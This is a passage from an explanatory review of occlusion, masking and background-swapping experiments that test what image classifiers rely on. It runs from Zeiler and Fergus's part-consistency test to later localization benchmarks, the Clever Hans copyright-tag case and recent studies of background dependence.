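The projections still appear to show something about the feature. For the grass feature, the nine photographs had different objects in the foreground, but the projections showed mainly the grass. A procedure that only copied the image would have shown the objects too. Mahendran and Vedaldi also couldn't get a copy of the 2013 network, and the deconvnet pictures they made with standard networks were less sharp than the published ones. So the feature may have influenced the original projections more than it influenced theirs.

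To test the details, an experimenter would have to hide small pieces inside the projection, such as the nose but not the eyes, and compare the drops. Zhou's group used 11-pixel patches, which are small enough for this. Recording several features at once would also help show whether each is sensitive to the details in its own projection and not to those in the others.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, ran a larger experiment with a similar aim, using GoogLeNet. They reasoned that if a picture shows what drives a feature, a person who has seen it should be able to predict the effect of hiding part of an image. They used a different kind of picture, made by a program that adjusts an image until it activates the feature as strongly as possible. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph,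 each with a 90 by 90 pixel patch covering a different place, and had to choose the copy that activated the feature more strongly.

People who saw no pictures of the feature were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who saw the synthetic pictures were right 67% of the time, and ordinary photographs that strongly activated the feature worked about as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible gave 63%. So the pictures helped a little, but much less than their clarity might suggest. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a patch of fixed size limits how precisely the test can cover the part that matters. The 2013 check has the same limitation.

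### Hiding the same part in different dogs

Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test whether a convnet treats the same body part alike in different images. Some older recognition systems matched parts explicitly, for instance by storing the typical arrangement of eyes and nose in a face. A convnet has no built-in mechanism for this, but it might learn an equivalent one. In the preprint, they call this test "correspondence analysis", though "part-consistency test" is more descriptive.

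They took five random photographs of dogs facing the camera and hid the same part in each, such as the left eye. For each photograph i and layer l, they subtracted the features with the part hidden from the features of the original:

ε(i) = x(i) − x̃(i)

Here x(i) lists all the feature values in the layer for the original photograph, and x̃(i) lists them for the covered one. They kept only the sign of each difference, which records whether hiding the part made the feature weaker or stronger. Then they compared the signs between photographs:

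Δ = Σ H(sign ε(i), sign ε(j)), with the sum running over all pairs i ≠ j.

H is the Hamming distance, the number of positions where two lists differ. A low Δ means that hiding the part changes the features in much the same way in every dog image.

For example, in a layer with six features, hiding dog A's left eye might change the features from (5, 0, 3, 0, 2, 0) to (2, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0). The difference is (3, −1, 0, 0, 2, 0) and the signs are (+, −, 0, 0, +, 0). If the signs for dog B are (+, −, 0, +, 0, 0), the lists differ in the fourth and fifth places, so the Hamming distance is 2, or 0.33 as a fraction of the six features.

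Results of the part-consistency test, from Zeiler and Fergus (lower means more consistent):

| Layer | Random part of the dog | Nose | Left eye | Right eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.067 ± 0.007 |
| 7 | 0.073 ± 0.014 | 0.069 ± 0.011 | 0.068 ± 0.013 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |

These values can't come straight from the formula, because a sum of Hamming distances is a whole number. Zeiler and Fergus label the values "Mean Feature Sign Change", which suggests that they divided by the number of features and the number of pairs, although the formula doesn't show this. If the layer-5 list has 9,216 values, 0.067 means that two dogs differ in about 617 of them on average. The formula counts each of the ten pairs twice, so the sum before dividing would be about 12,300.

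In layer 5, the values for the eyes and nose are lower than the value for random parts, and Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network establishes "some degree of correspondence". The difference is clear for the eyes but less certain for the nose, because the ranges overlap. In layer 7, the four values are practically the same, and they suggest this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

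The test appears only in Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 preprint. They left it out of the 2014 conference paper without explaining why, though they kept the projection check. The preprint's discussion section summarizes the occlusion experiments but doesn't mention the test.

### Same part or same position?

The layer-5 result might also be explained by the position of the eyes in the photographs, which the preprint doesn't discuss. This is an inference from the experiment's design, not a published finding. All five dogs face the camera, so their left eyes are probably in similar places. Layer 5 keeps a rough record of position, because its 9,216 values form 256 feature maps, each a 6 by 6 grid. One step in the grid corresponds to 32 pixels in the photograph, so the eyes don't have to line up exactly to affect the same grid positions. Random parts would usually affect different ones.

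This alone can lower Δ. The values in the table are all far below the 0.5 that random plus and minus signs would give, so most features probably didn't change. A feature that changes in one dog but not the other counts as a difference. Suppose hiding any part changes 500 of the 9,216 values. If two random parts affect entirely different values, the lists differ in 1,000 places, or 0.109 of the total. Now suppose two left eyes share half of their affected values because they are in similar positions, and the shared values change in random directions. The lists then differ in the 500 unshared values and half of the 250 shared ones, for a total of 625, or 0.068.

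Those results are very close to the published 0.107 and 0.067, although the calculation assumes that the features don't respond to eyes in any consistent way. The numbers of affected values are invented, so the calculation shows only that position could account for the published values, not that it did. The layer 7 result also fits this explanation, since the fully connected layers have no grid.

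Two controls could have tested whether the low Δ for the eyes came from the eyes themselves or only from their position. One is to hide the same arbitrary spot, say 40 pixels below the centre, in all five photographs. If Δ were as low as for the eyes, position would be enough to explain the result. The other is to shift some of the photographs so that the eyes fall on different grid positions. If Δ stayed low after the grids were realigned, the features would be responding to the eyes themselves.

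Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) later avoided the problem in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* by reading the features at the part itself. They used photographs in which people had marked points such as eyes, noses and wheels. At each point they took the values of all the feature maps at the nearest grid position, and trained a simple classifier to name the point from those values alone. Without the grid position, the classifier couldn't succeed just because left eyes tend to be in the same part of the picture.

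Across twenty kinds of object, the classifier was right 56% of the time with layer-4 features and 54% with layer-5 features. The best result with SIFT, a standard hand-designed description of image patches, was 51%. The gap was larger for dogs, with 51% for layer 4 and 50% for layer 5, against 38% for SIFT. This is better evidence that a convnet's features distinguish parts than the five dogs provide. However, the classifier's accuracy shows only that the features contain this information, and the network may not use it.

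Long and colleagues also moved their classifiers around the marked points one pixel at a time. For a cat's left eye and nose, the strongest response was often closer to the correct point than the grid spacing would suggest. So the features can locate a part quite finely, even though their theoretical receptive fields are 131 to 163 pixels wide.

Position can still mislead much newer networks. Wang (2026), in *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, tested whether features can tell a left part from its right counterpart, such as a left eye from a right eye, in pairs of photographs. One of the networks was DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. Wang isolated the component of its features that changes when the image is mirrored. When the correct part was on the same side of the object in both photographs, this component favoured it 86.66% of the time. When the wrong part was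 on that side instead, the component favoured the correct one only 19.63% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

MARCO, a network adapted for matching parts, did much better, at 95.27% and 86.16%, so features can learn to tell left from right even when position is misleading. But a test can show this only if it includes such cases. With five dogs that all face the camera, it is hard to distinguish features that recognize the left eye from features that respond to its usual position.

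## Occlusion maps scored against annotated objects

Zeiler and Fergus judged their occlusion maps by eye, on three photographs. To measure how often such maps match an object's position, researchers need many photographs in which people have marked the objects with boxes or with masks that follow the outlines. By 2014, ImageNet had boxes for more than half a million photographs. Researchers could therefore train a classifier on labels alone, use the drops in its score when parts of the image are covered to produce boxes, and compare these with the boxes people had drawn.

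### Turning drops into boxes

Bazzani, Bergamo and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Taught Object Localization with Deep Networks*, did this with a network of Krizhevsky's design. They hid a rectangular region b of a photograph x by filling it with the average colour of the training images, and measured the drop

d(b) = max(f(x) − f(x with b hidden), 0)

where f is the network's output for the correct class. Taking the maximum with zero discards cases in which hiding a region raises the output. When the correct class isn't known, the method adds up the drops for the five most probable classes instead.

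A square of fixed size rarely fits an object, so they let the photograph determine the regions. A segmentation program divides it into small segments, and the method hides the box around each one. Hiding only the segment caused smaller drops, because it left a silhouette that still helped the network recognize the object. The method then merges the two most similar regions, and repeats this until one region covers the whole photograph. Similarity has four equally weighted parts: how alike the drops are, how alike the network's features are, how small the regions are, and how closely they fit together. For regions with drops d₁ and d₂, the part that compares the drops is

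s = 1 − |d₁ − d₂| · max(1 − d₁, 1 − d₂)

Drops of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.95, while drops of 0.1 and 0 give 0.90, although both pairs differ by 0.1. The rule therefore favours joining two regions that both matter, such as a dog's head and body. After forming all the boxes, the method ranks them by their drops.

Bazzani and colleagues counted a box as correct if its intersection over union with an annotated box was at least 0.5. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of the same size score exactly 0.5 if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the method's top-ranked box found 23.4% more objects than BING's. BING, the best earlier method, proposes boxes likely to contain an object of any kind. The gain is relative, so if BING had found 30 of every 100 objects, the new method would have found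 37.

They also tested a plain sliding occluder in several sizes, modelled on Zeiler and Fergus's test. Its top-ranked box found 18 percentage points fewer objects than the top-ranked box from their own method. Both methods rank boxes by the same kind of score drop, so most of this gap probably comes from the segmentation and merging. The score drops also helped with the merging, since leaving them out of the similarity rule lowered precision by 8% and recall by 10%. The drops therefore show roughly where the object is, but the method needs segmentation to find its edges, much as Simonyan's group needed colour segmentation to get boxes from gradient maps.

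Bazzani and colleagues also trained object detectors for 200 classes, using boxes from different sources. Detectors trained on human boxes reached a mean average precision of 25.40%. Those trained on boxes from occlusion reached 20.43%, and did better than the detectors trained on human boxes in 41 classes. This is impressive for a method that uses only class labels, but occlusion added less than one point over boxes from BING, which doesn't hide anything and gave 19.55%.

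Bazzani and colleagues describe two failures that are relevant to the question of context. In a photograph of two golden retrievers, hiding one dog barely lowered the output, since the other was still visible. In a photograph of a bald eagle, hiding the bird also made little difference, although there was no second eagle. They thought the network was most likely using the background, whose colours it had learned to associate with eagles. They didn't change the background to check. Both photographs count as errors when scored against boxes, but only the eagle photograph is evidence that the classifier relied on context.

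### What remains of a simplified scene

Zhou and colleagues removed the least important segments from photographs and examined what remained. The classifier was their scene network, trained on 2.4 million photographs in 205 categories such as bedroom and art gallery.

They first used a program to segment the images automatically, and noticed that the simplified bedroom images usually still contained the bed. To count how often this happened, they repeated the procedure on photographs in which people had outlined and named the objects.

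How often the simplified image still contained an object, from Zhou and colleagues:

| Scene | Objects kept |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

The training labels named only scenes, not objects such as beds. The network could have learned to recognize bedrooms from their overall layout or from textures, but the bed nearly always survived. This suggests that the network had learned to respond to beds because they help to identify bedrooms. The bed's size probably doesn't explain the result, because walls also take up a lot of a bedroom photograph and survived much less often.

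The result's implications for object classifiers are less clear. The bed is part of what a scene classifier's label describes, but it would only be context for a lamp classifier. A network that learns to recognize beds without bed labels could also learn to use them as evidence for lamps. As with Bubbles, the result also applies only when most of the photograph is removed. If the rest of the bedroom were visible, the wardrobe and curtains might make up for a hidden bed.

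The simplified scenes are good evidence that a network's output can depend on particular objects even when it was trained without object labels. They don't show that the procedure can outline an object, because people drew the outlines beforehand.

### Learned masks and the pointing game

Both the size and the shape of a sliding square are arbitrary. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, had a program search for the best region to hide instead. It gives every pixel u a mask value m(u) between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel as it is and 0 blurs it completely. The program then looks for the mask that minimizes

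λ · Σ (1 − m(u)) + f(x blurred according to m)

The first term measures the amount of blurring and the second is the class probability, so the program finds a small region that, when blurred, makes the probability drop sharply. The constant λ controls how heavily the formula penalizes blurring more pixels. Because the formula has a derivative with respect to each mask value, the program can improve all the values together at each of its 300 steps.

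A program allowed to choose any mask can also find one that disrupts the network's prediction without hiding the object. In an early version, the program drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another photograph it added sharp marks to the sky instead of deleting a pole. Fong and Vedaldi made such masks harder to find by using a coarse mask, penalizing abrupt changes in it, and shifting it slightly at random during the search.

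"Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation" compared its learned masks with a plain occluder and several backward-pass methods in two tests. The box test kept the part of each map above a threshold, drew a box around it, and compared that box with the annotated one in about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The paper tried three rules for setting the threshold. The pointing game checked whether the highest point of each map lay on an object of the right class. It used about 20,000 photographs from COCO, many of which contain several kinds of object.

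The table gives each method's lowest box error across the three rules. Grad-CAM combines a late layer's feature maps using weights from the gradient. Excitation backprop passes a class signal down through the layers, and its contrastive version subtracts a second signal to isolate what is specific to the class.

Scores from Fong and Vedaldi, in percent. "Difficult" photographs contain at least two classes of object, and the target class covers less than a quarter of the image:

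| Map | Box error (lower is better) | Pointing game, all | Pointing game, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | not tested | 27.93 | 17.86 |
| Gradient map | 41.7 | 36.40 | 28.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.5 | 41.10 | 30.59 |
| Excitation backprop | 38.7 | 41.78 | 32.73 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 57.0 | 50.95 | 41.99 |
| Plain occluder | 48.6 | 44.50 | 36.45 |
| Learned mask | 43.1 | 37.49 | 30.64 |

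The plain occluder did poorly on boxes but well in the pointing game. Its box error was between 48.6% and 51.2% across three threshold rules, and the learned mask had a lower error under all three. In the pointing game, it did better than every other method in the table except contrastive excitation backprop, which had the highest box error of all. On the difficult photographs, its peak was on the right object twice as often as the centre of the image was. The centre is an important comparison because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

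These results make sense if the occlusion map highlights one important part of the object, which is enough for a hit in the pointing game but not for a good bounding box. Looking at only one column would therefore give a misleading impression of the method.

The peak of the occlusion map fell outside the object in more than half of the photographs. One possible reason is that the occluder, a 35-pixel square from Fong and Vedaldi's supplement, could cover a small object together with much of its surroundings. The network may also have failed to recognize the object or relied on something else in the photograph.

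In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the learned mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. When they blurred each by hand, blurring the spoon lowered the probability of that label more. Spoons also appeared to be more common than jars in the ImageNet photographs of chocolate sauce they looked through. Scored against a box around the sauce, the mask would be wrong, although it correctly showed which object the network relied on more. They designed the masks to find small decisive regions and accidental associations like this one, so they hadn't expected them to do especially well on box or pointing tests.

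### The most telling part or the whole object

A classifier doesn't need to use the whole object, so an accurate map can leave most of it out. Fong and Vedaldi tested this for animals, using 3,558 photographs in which people had marked eyes and feet. In all 76 animal classes, the learned masks indicated that the eyes were more important than the feet on average. The difference was large for tigers but tiny for bison.

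In *Class Correlation affects Single Object Localization using Pre-trained ConvNets*, Pokkalla, Sekhri and colleagues (2017) searched for objects by repeatedly shrinking a region, guided by how the network's output changed when they blackened candidate regions or cropped the image to them. Across 1,900 photographs, the overlap with the annotated boxes began to fall after the third round, as the search closed in on smaller features. One explanation is that ImageNet has many classes that look alike. They point out that a network trained to tell dog breeds apart has to rely on details that differ between them, because a general dog shape doesn't help.

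This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the candidates in each round were smaller than the region before, so the overlap had to fall eventually. The comparison between classes is mixed. The search did stop early, on larger regions, for sofas and dining tables, which they say have no close relatives in ImageNet. But cats, which have several, were among the easiest objects to localize in the first rounds. A better test would be to train one network on many dog breeds and another on a single "dog" class, then compare their maps.

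Singh, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Hide-and-Seek*, tried to solve the problem by changing the training. They argue that hiding patches of a test image, as Zeiler and Fergus and Bazzani's group did, comes too late, because the network has already learned to rely on the most informative part. So they divided each training image into a grid and hid each patch with probability one half, choosing new patches each time the image came up. They left test images whole. If a dog's face is hidden during training, the network can lower its loss only by using the legs, the tail or something else still visible.

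The boxes came from class activation maps, which add up the last layer's feature maps, each multiplied by its weight for the class. The share of correct boxes on ImageNet rose from 54.90% to 58.75% with a modified version of Krizhevsky's network, and from 58.41% to 60.29% with GoogLeNet.

However, training with hidden patches can make a network use more of the context as well as more of the object. In one photograph of a fence, the network trained this way also highlighted the house behind the fence. Singh and colleagues explain that houses often appear with fences, so the network learned to use the house when parts of the fence were hidden. This training also produces a different network. If the original network relied mainly on the dog's face, a map showing only the face was correct, even if the retrained network's map is fuller.

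The size of the improvement is also in doubt. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) re-tested Hide-and-Seek and four other methods meant to improve on class activation maps. They gave every method the same number of annotated images for tuning and used the best threshold for each. The threshold matters because hiding patches spreads the map out, which produces larger boxes at a fixed threshold, and lowering the threshold can enlarge the original map's boxes in the same way. On ImageNet, plain class activation maps gave 63.5% correct boxes on average over three networks, and Hide-and-Seek changed this by −0.1 points. Singh's group had used different networks, but none of the other four methods gained more than 0.3 points either.

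Choe and colleagues also scored a blob placed in the middle of each image, regardless of what the image showed. It gave a correct box for 52.5% of the ImageNet photographs. Fong and Vedaldi's plain occluder was correct for 48.8% to 51.4%, depending on the threshold rule. The two studies chose thresholds differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a plain occlusion map produces boxes about as well as always guessing the middle.

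Better maps might not fix this. Choe and colleagues proved that even perfect knowledge of how strongly each patch predicts the label may not separate an object from its background. In an invented example, the probability that a photograph is labelled "duck" is 0.95 if a patch shows a duck's head, 0.6 if it shows water, and 0.4 if it shows a duck's feet. A threshold low enough to include the feet will also include the water. A threshold can isolate the whole duck only if every part of the duck predicts the label at least as well as every part of the background.

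"Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right" didn't score occlusion maps, and its proof concerns the probability of a class given a patch, not the drop in output from hiding that patch. But an occlusion map for a duck has the same difficulty whenever hiding some water lowers the output more than hiding the duck's feet, because any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps that water. The paper suggests adding photographs of water without ducks to the training set, much as Torralba and Efros recommended for boats, or using a few boxes directly. A simple model trained on ten annotated images per class gave 66.3% correct boxes, more than any of the methods trained on labels alone.

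### Chest X-rays and recent benchmarks

In medicine, a heatmap that leaves out part of a lesion or points to the wrong place could mislead a doctor. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven heatmap methods, including occlusion, on networks that detect ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others marked the same X-rays to show how well people agree. All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM did best overall, but the peak of its heatmap landed on the finding 29% less often than a radiologist's chosen point.

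The occluder was 40 pixels wide and moved 40 pixels at a time over images 320 pixels wide, so each map had only 8 by 8 blocks. That is too coarse to outline a small lesion, whatever the network has learned, so the test put occlusion at a disadvantage.

Saporta and colleagues point out that a low score may be due to the network or to the heatmap. The network was very good at detecting pacemakers, tubes and other devices, but Grad-CAM's peak was on the device in only about 36% of cases. Either the network was using other clues, or Grad-CAM was misrepresenting the clues it used. Occlusion reduces this doubt, because a peak away from the device means that hiding that place lowered the output, although the occluding square itself could have caused the drop, rather than the loss of what it covered.

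Two studies from 2026 show how much a localization score depends on the way it is calculated. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 heatmap methods, including occlusion, on eight networks, from convnets to several kinds of vision transformer. Grad-CAM and a variant of it had the highest pointing scores on most of the networks when the target was a box. Scoring against masks that followed the objects' outlines showed that most of this advantage came from the boxes being too easy to hit. The rankings for convnets also didn't carry over reliably to transformers, so occlusion's good pointing score from 2017 may not apply to newer designs.

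The pointing game can also favour coarse maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a common scoring rule that counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest value lies on the object. A map made of large blocks can have thousands of tied pixels, and so thousands of chances to hit. Picking one tied pixel at random instead removed most of the advantage of two methods that score whole image segments at once. An occlusion map made with non-overlapping squares also has such blocks.

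*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) shows the need for simple controls most clearly. It tested maps for a network that recognizes AI-generated images, using 200 images in which the edited regions were known and served as targets. Occlusion had the best pointing score of the methods that produced a map for every image, at 0.605, but a control based on edges scored 0.650 and always choosing the centre scored 0.560. Occlusion also came first on the share of the map's total value that fell inside the edited region, with 0.287, though most of the value was still outside.

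An annotation alone cannot show what a network relies on. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) makes this point about the pointing game, which measures only whether a map overlaps the object. In an occlusion experiment, a drop in the output when a region is covered is evidence that the output depends on that region, and the annotation identifies what was there. Zhou's simplified scenes therefore support the claim that networks localize objects, in the sense that their output depends on the object's region. Fong and Vedaldi's pointing scores support the claim that the map's peak lies on the object, though for fewer than half of their photographs. Bazzani's combination of occlusion and segmentation produced boxes around whole objects, which the plain sliding square has not done well.

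## Experiments that change the background or remove the object

To test more directly how much a classifier uses the background, researchers can replace the whole background and keep the object, or remove the object and keep the background. Bazzani's group found that hiding a bald eagle barely changed their network's output, but they ran neither test, so they could only guess that the background was responsible.

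### Networks trained on objects or backgrounds alone

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) used ImageNet's bounding boxes to make two sets of images. For the object set, they cropped each photograph to the smallest rectangle containing all its boxes. For the background set, they kept the whole photograph but blacked out every box. They trained AlexNet separately on objects, backgrounds and whole photographs, then tested each version on all three.

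Share of 50,000 test images classified correctly, from Zhu and colleagues (guessing would give 0.1%):

| Trained on | Whole photographs | Objects | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.19% | 50.73% | 3.83% |
| Objects | 33.42% | 60.82% | 1.44% |
| Backgrounds | 4.26% | 1.69% | 14.41% |

A network trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, picked the missing object's class out of 1,000 about one time in seven. Backgrounds therefore contain a lot of information about the label, but an ordinary network may not use much of it.

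The first row is closer to the question Zeiler and Fergus asked. It amounts to a grey-square test in which the patch always fits the object, on 50,000 photographs instead of three. The ordinary network lost more than nine tenths of its correct answers when the object was covered, and kept most of them when only the object was left. This is much better evidence that the output depends mainly on the object than the 2013 maps were. But the network's 3.83% accuracy with the object covered is still 38 times the rate for guessing, so it was getting some information from the rest of the image.

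The black boxes make that figure hard to interpret. The ordinary network had not trained on photographs with large black rectangles, which may have disrupted its use of the background. Some test images were also almost entirely black, because the object filled the frame. But the shape of a rectangle can help identify the object, since a tall, narrow one suits a bottle better than a bus. The object crops also contain some background, because a box around an animal usually includes some grass.

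Zhu and colleagues also gave the task to people, after merging the 1,000 classes into 127 to make it manageable. On objects, people were right 81.25% of the time and AlexNet 75.32%. On backgrounds, people were right 18.36% of the time and AlexNet 41.65%. The second comparison is a bit unfair, since AlexNet, unlike the volunteers, had trained on 289,031 photographs with blacked-out objects. Still, it shows that how well people guess an object from its background doesn't reliably predict how well a network can.

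### Swapping backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They grouped the images into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. They made the backgrounds by covering each original object with repeated strips of the scenery around it.

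In one set of composites, the new background came from a photograph of the same class, and in another, from a photograph of a randomly chosen class. Both sets have cut-out edges and mismatched lighting, so the effects of these flaws should largely cancel out in a comparison. Xiao and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between the two sets the background gap, and it measures how much a network depends on a background that fits the class.

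Accuracy of five networks trained on ImageNet, from Xiao and colleagues, in percent (the gap is in percentage points):

| Standard ImageNet test | Original photographs, nine classes | Background only | Same-class background | Random-class background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9 | 91.0 | 15.7 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| 77.2 | 95.6 | 11.9 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
| 77.6 | 96.2 | 17.8 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
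| 78.5 | 95.8 | 20.7 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 |
| 80.0 | 96.8 | 20.6 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 |

The object matters more than the background. The networks were right 56 to 78% of the time when the object was on a background from a random class, and 12 to 21% of the time when they saw only the background. But a gap of 6 to 14 points is hard to reconcile with the statement in Zeiler's thesis that the background is "irrelevant to predicting the class".

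The same-class composites are an essential control. Moving an object onto another background of its own class lowered accuracy by 11 to 21 points, which was more than the background gap for every network. Comparing random-class backgrounds only with the original photographs would therefore have more than doubled the apparent effect of changing the background's class. However, bad edges may not explain all of the loss on same-class backgrounds. A dog pasted halfway up a hedge has lost its normal relation to the scene, even if the hedge came from another dog photograph. If networks use that relation, the background gap understates how much they depend on context.

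More accurate networks were generally better at classifying backgrounds alone and less easily misled by the wrong background. The abstract of *Noise or Signal* reports only that they tend to depend on backgrounds less, and omits that they classify backgrounds better. The trend is also loose. Two networks have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 77.2% and 77.6%, but one loses twice as much accuracy as the other when the background is wrong.

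Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on only the nine broad classes had larger gaps, of 13 to 22 points. When they trained networks on the same photographs with 144 narrow classes, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, even though lawns don't help to tell dog breeds apart. Using more photographs hardly changed the gap, so the reason for the larger gaps is still unclear.

Two other figures from this work are less alarming than they sound. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network answer with the background's class. Xiao and colleagues searched through many backgrounds for the worst one, so this figure is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. They also estimate that a network needed the background for about 35% of the photographs, counting those it classified correctly but got wrong when the object was on a random-class background. Such failures can also come from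 a ragged edge or a conflicting background, neither of which means that the network needed the original background.

Training on objects with random backgrounds can remove much of a network's dependence on the background. A network trained this way was right only 15% of the time when shown backgrounds alone. On images that combined an object with a background from a random class, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a normally trained network. It was less accurate on unaltered photographs, as we'd expect if backgrounds are useful there.

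### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

Any test with cut-outs leaves some doubt about whether the network is reacting to the cutting. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) avoided this problem by using photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras in the wild triggered by heat or movement. Each camera records the same background repeatedly, with different animals in front of it.

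In "Recognition in Terra Incognita" (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona used 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, to recognize 15 kinds of animal at ten of the places. Then they tested it on images taken on other days at those ten places and on images from nine new places. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar places and 41.04% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

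Familiar backgrounds are only part of the explanation. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested the network on images cropped to the animals' bounding boxes, the error rate still rose from 8.14% at familiar locations to 19.56% at new ones. New locations also differ in lighting, cameras, distances and angles. The increase was half as large in percentage points as for full photographs, but removing the background may not be the only reason, because cropping also enlarges the animal and removes the need to find it.

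The test is also severe because the training photographs come from only ten places. A network trained on hundreds of photographs of coyotes in front of the same bush can easily learn to associate the two, whereas ImageNet's photographs come from a huge number of places. The result is therefore less informative about how much a network trained on ImageNet uses context. It is a good reason to test wildlife classifiers at new sites, and *WildIng* (2026) still uses these photographs to do so.

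### Transplanted objects

An object detector draws a box around each object and names it. Its training data include these boxes, but what lies outside a box can still affect whether it detects the object inside. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places in a picture of a living room. The detector missed the elephant at some positions and called it a chair at one. It also sometimes stopped detecting other objects in the room, such as a cup and a book.

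To see how common this was, they moved transplanted objects across 29 photographs in steps of five pixels. At each position, they compared the boxes and labels of the original objects with those from the unaltered photograph. Under a fairly lenient matching criterion, an average overlap of at least 0.5, the detections changed at 20.6% of positions. When they left out every position where the new object covered any of the original ones, this fell to 4.5%. Most of the effect was therefore ordinary occlusion, but the detector sometimes changed its output for an object that the new one did not cover.

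In one photograph, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Rosenfeld and colleagues blacked out everything outside the detection's box, and the label stayed the same. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". Then they filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog". So pixels both inside and outside the box affected the cat's label, even though they weren't part of the cat. This is only one example, and random noise is an unusual background.

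Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge other explanations. Pasted objects have abrupt edges, and a detector may never have trained on a scene with both an elephant and books. Copying an object to another place in its own photograph had similar effects, so the strange combinations are less likely to be the whole explanation, but this doesn't rule out the edges. Detectors also discard boxes that overlap too much with a better one. If the elephant hides one object, a box that the detector would have discarded may survive, and other detections can change as a result. That would be a side effect of how detectors choose boxes, a step that image classifiers don't have.

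### Horses and a copyright tag

These experiments test only the changes that someone thought to make. A heatmap can draw attention to something that nobody suspected, and the best-known example involves photographs of horses. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, reported it first, and Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied it further. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it.)

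They compared a convnet with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarizes hand-designed features from across the image. Both recognized horses in the Pascal 2007 photographs about equally well, with an average precision of 81.60% for the convnet and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. They made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the class score and works backward, dividing each value among the inputs that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share of the score.

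The convnet's heatmap covered the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's covered the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in the years researchers had been using the collection.

The case is convincing because Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. Without the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labeled the picture "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the convnet's output.

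The convnet got it right in this story, though people sometimes tell it as a warning about neural networks. Similarly, for boats, the older classifier relied on the water, while the convnet relied on the boat and even found evidence for "boat" in a shipwreck on land. This agrees well with Zeiler and Fergus's conclusion.

Bach and colleagues went further and concluded that deep networks ignore context, which is too strong given the background gap. One reason for the disagreement may be their measure, which divides the average relevance of a pixel outside the object's box by the average inside. If the box takes up a fifth of the image and the ratio is 0.25, the two regions have the same total relevance, because there are four times as many pixels outside. Yet the low ratio makes it look as if the network mostly ignores the background.

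The convnet also had a flaw. The training program had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels at their borders. This often added plain blue strips to photographs of aeroplanes, and the convnet used them as evidence for "aeroplane". Filling the borders in a different way had a strong effect on its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by eye, and found it only when a program grouped similar heatmaps.

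### Current classifiers and vision-language models

Much newer networks still use the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 of them, including convnets, vision transformers and one version of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Putting objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points from the original photographs. When shown backgrounds without the objects, six representative networks classified 13.3% of images correctly on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

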